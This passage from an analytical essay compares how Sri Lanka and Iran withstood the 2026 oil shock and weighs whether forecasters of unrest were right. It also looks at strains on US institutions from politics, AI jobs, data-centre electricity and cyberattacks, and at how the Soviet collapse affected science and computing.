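Sri Lanka went through both oil shocks, which allows a rough comparison. In March 2022 it had almost no usable reserves and no IMF programme, and its president had only just agreed to work with the fund. In March 2026 it had $7 billion in reserves and a three-year-old IMF programme.

IMF staff announced in April that the next payment would depend on fuel and electricity prices that covered costs and on protection for the poor (IMF, 2026). The government met the pricing condition, and in May the IMF released about $695 million and let the government aim for a smaller budget surplus than planned. The oil shock and a cyclone still did damage. Daily FT's *IMF cuts Sri Lanka growth forecast to 3%, allows temporary fiscal easing* (2026) reports that the IMF lowered its forecast of end-year reserves by $861 million.

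IMF staff credited the authorities' prompt action with helping to preserve economic and social stability, though the fund was praising its own programme and so was not a neutral judge. In September distributors were holding back fuel while they waited for a price rise, and ministers were again discussing subsidies. Still, the government neither defaulted nor fell, even though the supply disruption was much larger than in 2022.

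The comparison between 2022 and 2026 is imperfect because Sri Lankans had elected a new president and parliament in 2024. A government with a fresh mandate can probably ask more of people than the Rajapaksas could after the tax cuts and the fertiliser ban.

### Iran under war and blockade

Iran's government faced more strain in 2026 than any other. It had put down huge protests shortly before the war. The first day of strikes killed Khamenei, who had ruled since 1989, and other senior officials. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader under the constitution, chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him.

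The blockade then reduced Iran's oil income. The EIA estimated that by September Iran's production had fallen by 1.2 million barrels a day, about a third of its pre-war output. Attacks had also damaged its refineries, so Iran ran short of petrol despite being a major oil producer. In August the shortfall was 15 million litres a day, according to The Irish Times' *Long queues form at petrol stations in Iran* (2026).

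Iran had already seen nationwide protests over petrol in November 2019, when the government raised the price overnight by at least 50 per cent. Security forces crushed the protests within days, and Amnesty International documented more than 300 deaths.

In late November 2026, Iran's regime was still in place. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, continuing strikes on both sides and an American blockade of Iranian ports. Iran was setting terms for safe passage through the strait and its forces were still attacking ships, so the state had not lost control of its armed forces.

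Whether the regime changed depends on the definition. The designated body chose the new leader from the same inner circle, much as in Egypt after Sadat's assassination, so Geddes and colleagues would probably count one continuous regime. Djuve and colleagues use a finer definition, which might record a break if commanders of the Revolutionary Guards now make the important decisions, as is plausible after a wartime succession. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Iran restricts journalists and the internet, and exile groups that predict the regime's fall have an interest in it.

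Iran's survival is evidence that a regime with loyal security forces can withstand extreme strain for nine months. It is weaker evidence about the effects of energy strain alone. Foreign bombing may have rallied some Iranians to the government, and it gave the authorities a reason to treat any protester as a traitor. A fuel shortage in peacetime would have neither effect. Nine months is also short compared with the more than twelve years of severe sanctions that Saddam Hussein's government survived before an invasion removed it.

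### What the forecasters expected

In late June, with Brent near $70, analysts told Reuters that cheaper oil would not end the risk of unrest because households had already lost too much. Protests continued, but oil was expensive again within weeks, so nobody can tell whether the analysts were right.

Verisk Maplecroft considered India, Mexico, Brazil, Argentina, Colombia and Turkey among the countries most at risk. An analyst at Oxford Economics listed Ethiopia, Tanzania, Rwanda, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Nigeria and South Africa. People protested in Guatemala, Portugal and Syria in September, but those countries were on neither list. An analyst at Aviva Investors thought that Indonesia and the Philippines could absorb part of the shock through subsidies, but by September one was rationing petrol and bus drivers were on strike in the other. News reports are not a fair test of a ranking,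 because journalists pick out dramatic protests. But these reports give no reason to trust such lists with the harder task of predicting which governments will fall.

Verisk Maplecroft found that civil unrest worldwide had reached a six-year high in the second quarter of 2026. But its index covers the previous 12 months, only about four of which came after the war began. The earlier months included the uprising in Nepal and protests in Iran. Kenya's score improved slightly despite its fuel protests, perhaps because the country had seen deadly unrest the year before.

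The political effects of the shock may not be over. In Sri Lanka, the president fled more than two years after the tax cuts, and the fertiliser ban hurt most after the next harvest. About a third of the world's fertiliser supply normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Using Sri Lanka's experience, Artuc and colleagues estimated that a worldwide fertiliser shortage lasting into the October and November planting season would cut harvests by as much as 8 per cent for maize, 6 per cent for potatoes and 5 per cent for rice, and could raise food prices by around 15 per cent. They expected good harvests in 2026 to reduce the effect, and the International Energy Agency expects an oil surplus in 2027. But governments that borrowed to hold down fuel prices will have more debt to service by then, and some may have to raise food and fuel prices in the same year.

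## The United States, where AI itself strains institutions

Most of the governments hit hardest by the 2026 oil shock were in countries that play little part in frontier AI, but the United States hosts most of the leading AI companies. It is also rich, produces more oil than any other country and borrows in its own currency, which protects it from the kind of crisis that brought down the Rajapaksas. Forecasts of trouble in the United States therefore rest mainly on its politics, which AI now puts under more strain.

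### Turchin's forecast

In 2010, the journal *Nature* asked several scientists what the next decade would bring. Peter Turchin replied that instability would probably grow in the United States and western Europe. Violent unrest there had been declining for 25 to 40 years, so he was predicting a reversal.

He based the forecast on the political stress index, which multiplies popular hardship, competition within the elite and the weakness of the state. Turchin and Korotayev set out how hardship feeds elite competition in two further equations:

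de/dt = μ × (w₀ − w) / w

ε = (1 − λw) / e

Here e is the share of the population in the elite, w is the typical wage divided by GDP per head, and λ is the share of the population that works. When w falls below w₀, more people rise into the elite than drop out of it, and μ sets how fast this happens. Average elite income, ε, is the income workers don't receive, divided among the elite.

Suppose half the population works and the relative wage falls from 1 to 0.8. The elite's share of the economy then rises from 50 to 60 per cent. But if the elite also doubles from 1 to 2 per cent of the population, its average income falls from 50 to 30 times GDP per head, even though its total share has grown. Turchin calls this "elite overproduction".

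Putting the second equation into the index shows that elite competition grows with the square of e, so the result depends heavily on who counts as elite. If the elite were the richest 1 per cent, its share of the population could never grow. Turchin, in *A Chronicle of Revolution*, cites figures showing that the number of households worth at least $10 million, adjusted for inflation, rose tenfold in four decades. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* accuses him of switching between definitions, sometimes using income and sometimes rare positions such as elected office. It also argues that American graduates are doing well. Only about 5 per cent of recent graduates were unemployed, whereas South Korea's law schools in 1960 produced about 18 times as many graduates as the profession could absorb.

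The forecast itself did well. Demonstrations and riots in the United States both became roughly ten times as frequent after 2010. The data end in 2018, so they exclude the protests over George Floyd's murder. However, demonstrations were five times as common as riots after 2010, whereas riots had outnumbered peaceful demonstrations in the late 1960s. More serious violence may also be growing. According to the Stimson Center's *Is America Headed for Revolution?*, assassinations in Turchin's database were increasing even before the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025.

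Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos point out that one accurate forecast cannot validate a whole research programme. Turchin also describes events in stronger terms than his data require. He compares Donald Trump's 2016 victory to major revolutions because a rival elite took power with the support of discontented voters. But Trump's win in 2016, his loss in 2020 and his win in 2024 were all changes of government under the existing constitution. The attack on the Capitol in January 2021 delayed the count of electoral votes by only a few hours.

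In *America at 250* (July 2026), Turchin calls the American social system "extremely fragile" and considers serious violence likely. Most of the essay's data series end around 2010, but *The Structural-Demographic State of America VI* (Turchin 2026) reports that the negative trends in well-being have generally continued since 2015. Wages are a partial exception. *The Structural-Demographic State of America II* (Turchin 2025) shows that the real median wage stagnated until the late 1990s but had risen by 25 per cent by 2024. GDP per head rose faster, so wages still fell relative to it. One of the weaker points of Turchin's theory is its claim that people rebel because they are falling behind the economy, even as they can buy more.

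### A fiscal squeeze instead of a crisis

In *Using AI to model future societal instability*, Zeng, Blank and Schroeder instead expect ageing populations to leave governments with fewer taxpayers and more pensioners. Governments would then borrow, interest would take a growing share of the budget, and lenders would eventually demand higher rates or stop lending. Politics may gradually change direction as a result.

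| Country | Projected fall in the working-age share of the population | Forecast to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| China | About 15 percentage points from its 2010 peak | Fiscal crisis |
| United States | At most about 4 points | Stable, if politicians can agree on how to pay for pensions |
| India | About 2 points | Probably needs more tax revenue |
| Sweden | About 2 points | Stable |

The United States does well in this comparison partly because foreigners buy its bonds as a safe investment, which lets it run deficits that other countries could not. But its main public pension fund, Social Security, will be unable to pay full benefits in the 2030s unless Congress changes taxes or benefits.

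Zeng and colleagues projected each government's revenue and spending by extending the last three years of data in a straight line, assuming no pandemic, financial crisis or major war. This method can hardly predict a sudden crisis, so its result of "stable" is poor evidence against Turchin. They also gave their data to the AI model Claude, which made broadly similar predictions, but this is not an independent check because it used the same data.

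The result for China may matter more for AI. China has the American companies' closest competitors, and its government supports the industry with public money. If pensions and health care absorbed that money, Chinese AI development could slow even if the political system did not fail.

### Democracy and trust

Several organisations that rate democracies have lowered their ratings of the United States. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the country has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. V-Dem scores countries from 0 to 1, and the American score was about 0.85 from 2008 to 2013, according to *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (Wike, 2026). Pew Research Center reports that it was 0.57 in 2025, the lowest since 1965. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) gives the country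 81 out of 100, down from 93 in 2005. *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (Schmitz, 2026) reports that International IDEA also found its lowest American result in 50 years of measurement. These ratings depend heavily on the judgement of experts who all watch the same events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

American democracy has declined unevenly. V-Dem's measures of how far Congress and the courts constrain the president fell to their lowest levels in over a century, but Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* notes that V-Dem still considers American elections free and fair. The United States has moved towards partial democracy with factional politics, the most dangerous type of regime in Goldstone's model, though it is far richer than nearly all the countries where such regimes broke down.

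Trust in the federal government is also close to its record low. In September 2025, 17 per cent of Americans trusted it to do what is right always or most of the time, down from 22 per cent a year earlier, according to *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025). When the series began in 1958, about three-quarters did.

The third part of Turchin's index multiplies the national debt, as a share of GDP, by the share of people who distrust the government. In 1958 the debt was about 60 per cent of GDP, which gives a value of about 0.15 (0.6 × 0.25). With debt now around 120 per cent of GDP, the value is about 1.0 (1.2 × 0.83), more than six times as high. Even if trust fell to zero, this part of the index would rise by only another fifth. Most Americans have distrusted the federal government for most of the past half-century, and it has continued to collect taxes and hold elections.

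### Jobs

Persuasion's argument that American graduates are doing well could soon be out of date if AI takes over the work that junior lawyers, programmers and analysts do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records covering millions of workers and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. In the same year, the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption of the labour market as a whole. Both findings could be right, because recent graduates in a few occupations are a small share of all workers, but AI systems have become much more capable since then.

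In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen studied an earlier kind of automation, industrial robots. They found that support for Trump in 2016 rose more in areas where industry had installed more robots. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which decided the election, would have gone to Hillary Clinton if robot use had not grown in the years before the vote. The estimate is hypothetical, but it suggests that job losses can change who governs. Unemployed graduates might threaten a government more than unemployed factory workers, because graduates are better placed to organise, though they can also retrain more easily.

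Job losses could also strain the federal budget. Taxes on personal income and payrolls supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue. If AI moved income from wages to company profits, which are taxed more lightly, the government would lose revenue just as more people claimed benefits. Faster growth could make up the loss, but only if Congress found a way to tax the added income.

### Elections and information

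AI can persuade voters, at least in experiments. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. A pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. But participants had agreed to the conversation, and few voters would spend several minutes arguing with a chatbot that supports the other side.

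A more direct danger to a political system is that the losers of an election refuse to accept the result. AI can supply fake recordings of officials or ballots, and because such fakes exist, a guilty politician can dismiss a genuine recording as one of them. But after the 2020 election, a majority of Republicans told pollsters that Joe Biden had not won fairly, and they had been persuaded without AI, mainly by politicians and broadcasters they already trusted. AI makes such a campaign cheaper, but that matters less where cost was never the main obstacle.

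### Cyberattacks

In April 2022, the ransom gang Conti broke into the computers of Costa Rica's finance ministry. Officials had to shut down the tax and customs systems, some for weeks, and the president declared a national emergency. Conti urged Costa Ricans to overthrow their government. They did not, but the attack temporarily damaged the state's ability to collect revenue, one of its basic functions. A year earlier, another gang's attack had closed the Colonial Pipeline, the main fuel pipeline to the eastern United States, for nearly a week. Drivers emptied petrol stations, but deliveries recovered soon after the pipeline reopened.

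AI agents now let less skilled attackers attempt more attacks of this kind. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre thought good ordinary security would have stopped nearly all of them, but such security is uneven, especially in small towns and hospitals. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps them defend themselves, lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

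A single attack rarely does lasting political damage. Many simultaneous attacks on payment systems or power grids during another crisis would be harder to withstand, and no rich state has yet faced that.

### Electricity

Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expects them to use 950 by 2030, or about 3 per cent of world demand, according to Global Issues' *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide* (2026). That is growth of about 14 per cent a year. The strain is mostly local because data centres cluster. In Virginia, they used about a quarter of the state's electricity in 2023. A company can build and connect a large data centre in two to five years, while new transmission lines can take more than ten. Overloaded grids risk cascading failures, in which one disconnection sets off others.

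Data centres can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and sells 10 terawatt-hours, an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data centre buys another 2 terawatt-hours. If serving it adds $100 million a year, the average falls to about 9.2 cents, because the old costs are spread over more electricity. If it requires new lines and power stations costing $400 million a year, the average rises to about 11.7 cents.

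Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that, between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where electricity demand grew more. But spare capacity then ran short on the grid that PJM runs across all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations to be available, and the price in most of the region rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the later auction's $14.7 billion cost to data centres. Utilities pass such costs on to homes and businesses.

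In November 2025, Georgia voters elected Democrats to replace two Republicans on the commission that regulates electricity, after a series of bill increases and a dispute over power for data centres. Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data centre project in August 2025. Ohio's regulator has required new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Ireland has restricted new grid connections in Dublin, and the Netherlands limits where companies may build data centres.

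Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and another $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. That is a serious nuisance to developers, but worldwide investment in data centres in 2026 is around $800 billion. Companies can often build elsewhere or generate their own power. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, by Spencer and Singh for the IEA, examines the option of generating their own power. A council that weighs a project and votes it down slows AI by doing its job, so these refusals are not a sign of political failure.

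### Whether AI destroys institutions

Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, think AI does damage more fundamental than its effects on jobs or bills. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the free press. They use "institutions" to mean the shared norms and roles that make a field work, more than its buildings or staff.

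Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, summarizes its three charges against AI. First, people who rely on AI to think for them stop learning from experienced colleagues, so expertise dies out. Second, automated decisions skip the moments at which someone might object, so a court or newspaper loses chances to correct itself, and people have less reason to obey or believe it. Third, people who spend their time with compliant machines lose the habit of dealing with one another.

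Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, replied that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with ideal institutions rather than the ones many people actually deal with. For example, someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect advice from AI and no advice at all. Perlman wants to apply cost-benefit analysis to each use of AI. Horwitz thinks this partly misses the point, because Hartzog and Silbey fear an irreversible loss, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis may allow too much risk of that. But he adds that respect for institutional roles was declining well before AI.

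The trust figures support Horwitz on timing. Most of the fall in trust in the federal government happened in the 1960s and 1970s, so AI can at most be making an old problem worse. Hartzog and Silbey's argument is also hard to test, because nobody has a good measure of whether young judges or reporters are learning less. The argument bears on state failure only indirectly, since a country with a weak press and demoralised universities can still have a strong army and tax office, though fewer people would be able to stop those in power from misusing them.

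### Politics reaches the AI companies

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence contracts. Anthropic sued. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic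 asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Reasonable people can disagree about whether the designation was arbitrary. A military has grounds to worry about software whose maker could change how it behaves, but that worry applies to every company that updates its models, and the government acted against the one that had asked for limits. Whether or not the designation was arbitrary, a weak state could not have imposed it. The immediate effect on AI progress was probably small, because Anthropic's rivals could take over the military work. In the long term, the designation might make other companies less willing to refuse government requests.

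On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. Such a sweeping request will probably struggle, and it can succeed only if companies obey judges.

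Federal decisions about science and immigration affect AI development more slowly. In 2025, the National Science Foundation, which funds much basic research in computing, cancelled more than 1,500 grants. The White House then proposed to cut its budget by more than half, but Congress refused. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the usual route for skilled foreign workers. That autumn, the number of new foreign students fell by 17 per cent, according to the Institute of International Education. A frontier AI company can afford the visa fee for a researcher it wants, but a university or small start-up often can't. The companies would have fewer trained applicants years later, since well over half of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree abroad.

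### Whether weaker government would slow AI or speed it up

A government can lose capacity, or it can keep its capacity but lose the laws and checks that make it predictable. The two affect AI companies differently.

| Change in government | How it could slow AI | How it could speed AI up |
|---|---|---|
| It loses capacity | Permits and grid repairs stall; theft and sabotage become easier; lenders want higher returns | Nobody enforces safety rules or limits on pollution |
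| It keeps capacity but escapes legal checks | It can punish a company, cancel grants or close the border to researchers | It can override local objections and direct money and power to favoured companies |

The American evidence fits the second row better. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. Removing regulation this way took an assertive president, and such a president may also use that power against companies that welcome the deregulation.

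The decline in American democracy has not kept investors away, and data centre construction boomed while the country's democracy ratings fell. Investors may be right that the courts will protect their property. They may also be betting that their own companies will be among those the government favours, in which case their confidence would be a poor guide to the risk for the whole industry.

Less regulation could intensify the race between AI companies, in which each cuts back on testing for fear that a competitor will release first. A common rule would remove some of that fear, but a capable government would have to enforce it. Without an enforced rule, development would probably go faster for a time, but it would also be more accident-prone. A serious accident could lead to the bans that the companies had hoped to avoid.

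States and cities provide much of what a data centre needs from government, including building permits, regulation of electricity companies and most policing. Americans also rated democracy in their own communities above democracy at the national level in a survey of more than 23,000 adults (Fisher, 2026, *Assessing Democracy in America before the Midterms*). If the federal government were paralysed, existing data centres could therefore keep running for a long time, while visas, export licences and the defence of the chip trade, which only Washington can provide, could fall into disorder.

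## What the Soviet collapse did to research

Data centres could keep running for a long time under a paralysed government, but someone would still have to pay the researchers. The Soviet Union is the main case of a scientific superpower that stopped paying them. In 1988, it and its Eastern European allies had 26.6 per cent of the world's scientists and engineers, slightly more than North America, according to *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011). The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. This was not a state collapse by Lambach and colleagues' criteria, but research suffered severely.

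### How far oil brought down the Soviet Union

In *The Soviet Collapse* (2007), Yegor Gaidar, Russia's acting prime minister in 1992, blamed the collapse largely on grain and oil. State purchases of grain stayed at about 65 million tonnes a year from the 1960s to the late 1980s, while the urban population grew by 80 million. The Soviet Union imported grain to make up the shortfall and paid for it with oil revenue, because few foreigners wanted its machinery. In September 1985, Saudi Arabia stopped supporting the oil price. Saudi production rose fourfold within six months, the price fell to roughly a quarter of its earlier level, and by Gaidar's estimate the Soviet Union lost about $20 billion a year.

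Soviet leaders borrowed money instead of cutting food imports, cutting military spending or making Eastern Europe pay for its oil in dollars. In 1989 they tried to raise a loan from 300 banks, but only five were willing to take part. The remaining possible lenders were Western governments, which would not have lent to a state that was crushing protests by force. Gaidar thinks this is why Soviet troops did not save the communist governments of Eastern Europe.

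The economist Douglas Reynolds blames the Soviet collapse on the quantity of oil produced rather than its price. In *Peak oil and the fall of the Soviet Union* (2011), he argues that Soviet production had reached its peak. In his Resilience commentary, *Peak Oil and the Fall of the Soviet Union*, he puts the fall in production at 43 per cent and says it began before the fall in GDP. But production can also drop because a failing state stops maintaining its wells. By 2018 Russia was pumping almost as much oil as at its Soviet peak, which is hard to explain if its fields had simply run down.

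Cheap oil probably explains why Moscow ran out of money when it did, but not why 15 republics wanted to leave. Carnegie Endowment (2017) lists oil dependence as one cause alongside the arms race, an inflexible economy and leaders who failed to see how the world was changing. Shleifer and Vishny (1991) mention a coal strike and the loss of trade with Eastern Europe among the shocks people blamed at the time. A review in City Journal objects that Gaidar credits only economic forces and dismisses the role of dissidents such as Andrei Sakharov. Mexico and Indonesia also lost a great deal of oil income in 1986, and neither broke up.

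### Research loses its paymaster

In the late 1980s, about 97 per cent of the money for Soviet science came from the federal budget, according to *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002). About three-quarters of all research and development was related to defence, which the new Russian government wanted to cut. The figures below are for Russia alone.

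| | 1991 | 1993 | 1995 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal spending on civilian science, % of GNP | 1.03 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Civilian science, % of federal spending | 7.43 | 3.11 | 1.99 | 1.58 | 2.15 |
| Research staff, % of 1990 level | 86.3 | 67.7 | 54.6 | 44.0 | 44.9 |

Between 1991 and 1999, Russia's economy shrank by about a third and the share of it spent on science fell by more than two-thirds, so federal support for science fell by roughly 80 per cent. *Science in the New Russia* (Graham, Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) gives a larger fall, about tenfold, but may include military research, which suffered more than civilian science.

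Research funding fell partly because the government had less money, but also because science lost most of its share of what the government did spend. Dezhina and Graham explain that ministers regarded research as a luxury and were more concerned with satisfying striking miners and rebellious soldiers, who could threaten the government, than scientists, who could do little but hold meetings.

Researchers' average pay soon ranked tenth among eleven branches of the economy, above only culture and the arts. Heating and electricity became much more expensive when the government freed prices, and institutes practically stopped buying equipment so they could pay salaries. Directors rented out rooms and kept "ghost members" on their staff lists who earned their living elsewhere. By one anecdotal estimate, only a tenth of researchers still worked full-time in science. The number of papers from the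 former Soviet Union in the main international index dropped after 1991.

Far more people left science but stayed in Russia than emigrated, although emigration got the most attention. Estimates of how many researchers went abroad between 1993 and 1996 range from 7,000 to 40,000. Russia had about 1.9 million research staff in 1990, including technicians and support workers, and had lost more than a million of these jobs by 1998. Even the highest estimate of emigration would account for only a few per cent of that loss. Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that ten scientists changed profession inside Russia for each one who emigrated.

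Many of the scientists who emigrated also stopped working as scientists. About 70 per cent of those who left around 1990, many of them already well known abroad, continued their careers there, compared with only 20 to 40 per cent of those who left in 1992 and 1993. Much of the expertise Russia lost therefore did not reach laboratories abroad.

Younger researchers left in especially large numbers. Between 1994 and 1998, the share of researchers in their thirties fell from 24 to 18 per cent. This damage shows up late, because older scientists can go on publishing for years with nobody to succeed them. The physicist Zhores Alferov won a Nobel Prize in 2000 for work he had done about twenty years earlier.

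Foreign governments and charities kept much of the remaining research going. Vladimir Fortov, a former head of Russia's main research foundation, estimated that in 1995 they paid for about half of the country's basic science. Russian government funding began to recover in 1999, and the number of researchers stopped falling. Graham wrote in 2003 that Russian science had survived, at less than half its Soviet size.

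### What a year's salary could save

The financier George Soros ran the best-known of the rescue programmes. In 1993, his International Science Foundation gave $500 each to more than 26,000 scientists across the former Soviet Union. That was about a year's pay, and some scientists were earning $7 a month. To distribute the money quickly, the foundation kept the criteria simple. Applicants had to be basic researchers with a low enough income and at least three papers in approved journals since 1988, and they had to promise to spend most of 1993 on research.

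Grants usually go to the best applicants, who would have published more than others anyway. The foundation's rule let Ganguli avoid this problem by comparing scientists who were almost alike. For example, two physicists in Moscow might each have published two papers in 1992. The one with an earlier paper from 1988 would have qualified for the money, but the one whose earlier paper came out in 1987 would have received nothing.

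Many eligible scientists never applied, and matching names to papers introduced errors, so in Ganguli's data crossing the 1988 line raised the chance of receiving a grant by only 15 percentage points. At the same line, the average number of papers published from 1994 to 1997 rose by about 0.4. If the grants caused the whole rise, the effect on a scientist who received one because of the rule was

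effect of a grant = 0.4 / 0.15 ≈ 2.7 papers

Her full regression gives a smaller gain of 1.9 papers. Scientists who had just missed the cutoff published 1.7, so the grant still more than doubled output. It also raised the share of scientists still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by 40 percentage points, from about 50 per cent. Nearly all of this increase came from scientists outside Moscow, who had fewer other ways to fund their work. In Moscow, the grant instead made those who stayed in science less likely to emigrate.

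Dividing by a number as small as 0.15 magnifies any error, so the exact figures are uncertain. A simpler comparison, which counts everyone eligible whether or not they got the money, shows a rise of about 20 per cent in papers per year. The study also treats a scientist who stopped publishing in indexed journals as having left science, which will sometimes be wrong. But when Ganguli repeated the comparison at a cutoff that had no effect on eligibility, the jump disappeared. Her later article, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), again found that the grants more than doubled publications and kept people in research.

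By her rough calculation, the foundation paid about $100 for each extra paper. The cost was this low because the Soviet state had already paid for the scientists' training, and many of them wanted to keep doing research. The same effort would have cost much more ten years later, because a new generation would have needed training from the start.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

If research can simply move to another country, mathematics should have moved most easily, because it needs very little equipment. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), identified 12,224 Soviet mathematicians and found that 1,051 of them emigrated after the collapse, 336 to the United States. Those who moved to America had been unusually productive, publishing on average 10 more papers before 1992 than those who stayed.

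The Soviet mathematicians also brought ideas that Americans had hardly seen. Soviet censors had opened letters to foreign colleagues, and the two countries had specialised in different fields. In the 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 40% more papers than Americans on integral equations, but only 6% as many in statistics. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years taking one problem to every American who might know how to solve it before he found a Soviet visitor who could help. After 1990, the share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. Americans also cited old Soviet papers more often, so some of this knowledge had been in print for years before they used it.

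After Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States, Americans in the same fields published less than their earlier careers would have predicted. They became more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write a very influential paper. The emigrants' papers roughly made up for the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total had grown much. Their NBER paper, *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), attributes these results to competition for a nearly fixed number of research jobs and for space in journals.

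But if journals have limited space, the number of papers can't rise much however good the new ideas are, so counting papers probably understates what the world gained. Other fields may also have gained more than mathematics. In a separate study of Russian scientists who moved to the United States, Ganguli found signs that chemists and life scientists did more to spread new ideas than physicists and mathematicians.

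AI researchers who fled a failing state would be less likely than Soviet émigrés to push others out of a fixed number of posts, because AI companies have been expanding quickly. But they would need compute for their experiments. If chips were scarce, an extra hundred researchers at a company might mostly lengthen the wait for compute.

### What happened to Soviet computing

Computing is the closest Soviet parallel to AI, because it needed advanced factories as well as clever people. Soviet computing was in trouble long before the collapse. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*, based on information up to late 1984, put the Soviet lag at three years for internal memory and more than ten for the best magnetic storage. In 1988, the physicist Roald Sagdeev warned Mikhail Gorbachev that the heads of the supercomputer programme were hiding how far behind it had fallen. He got no answer, according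 to The Greek Courier (2025).

Chips were the worst problem. *High-Performance Computing*, by Goodman, Levin and other American and Russian specialists, reported that Soviet factories could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors. Western companies were by then putting well over a million on a chip. Soviet engineers compensated by linking many slow processors together and writing software that made the most of them.

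The best-known Soviet supercomputer, the Elbrus-2, was built for missile defence and nuclear weapons work. It did about as much per clock cycle as an American Cray X-MP, but the Cray's clock ran five times as fast. *The Elbrus-2* (Bochannek, 2013) describes years of delay caused by unreliable parts. Production ended in 1992 after about 200 processors.

Some designers of the Elbrus computer went on to work for American companies. Boris Babayan, one of its chief architects, lost the funding for his team in 1991, as he recalled in Computer History Museum's *Babayan, Boris oral history* (2012). Within a year the team had a contract to develop processors in Moscow for Sun Microsystems, a Californian computer company. Intel hired Babayan and many of his colleagues in 2004. Another Elbrus engineer, Vladimir Pentkovski, had already become a leading processor architect at Intel, according to The Register's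 *Intel uses Russia military technologies* (1999).

The designers thus found new employers, some of whom did not ask them to move. Foreigners had no similar use for the chip factories, and Russia has never caught up in making advanced chips.

The Soviet collapse hardly hurt the world's computer industry, because the leading companies were elsewhere and gained some good engineers. This limits the parallel with AI. The United States leads the AI field, so if it broke up, its researchers could not move to a more advanced industry elsewhere.

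### Losing people and losing buildings

Russia lost people and equipment at the same time, so we can't tell from its experience which loss did more harm. In Germany, the two losses came separately. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933, and Allied bombers destroyed many university buildings about a decade later. Some departments lost many of their scientists and others lost none, and the bomb damage was similarly uneven. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these differences to separate the two effects.

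| Loss | Fall in scientific output at first | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of human capital | 0.2 standard deviations | The fall persisted |
| 10 per cent of physical capital | 0.05 standard deviations | The fall did not persist |

Losing people thus did about four times as much harm as losing a similar share of buildings and equipment, and the harm lasted longer. The effect on students may have been one reason. Borjas and Doran recount Waldinger's earlier finding that doctoral students suffered when their distinguished professors left Germany, while the professors' colleagues did not become less productive.

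Laboratories in the 1930s were cheap by today's standards, and a theoretical physicist could work in a borrowed room. West Germany also became rich enough to rebuild. Waldinger's result would apply to AI only if a country that lost its data centres could afford new ones and find a willing supplier of chips.

### When a crisis speeds research up

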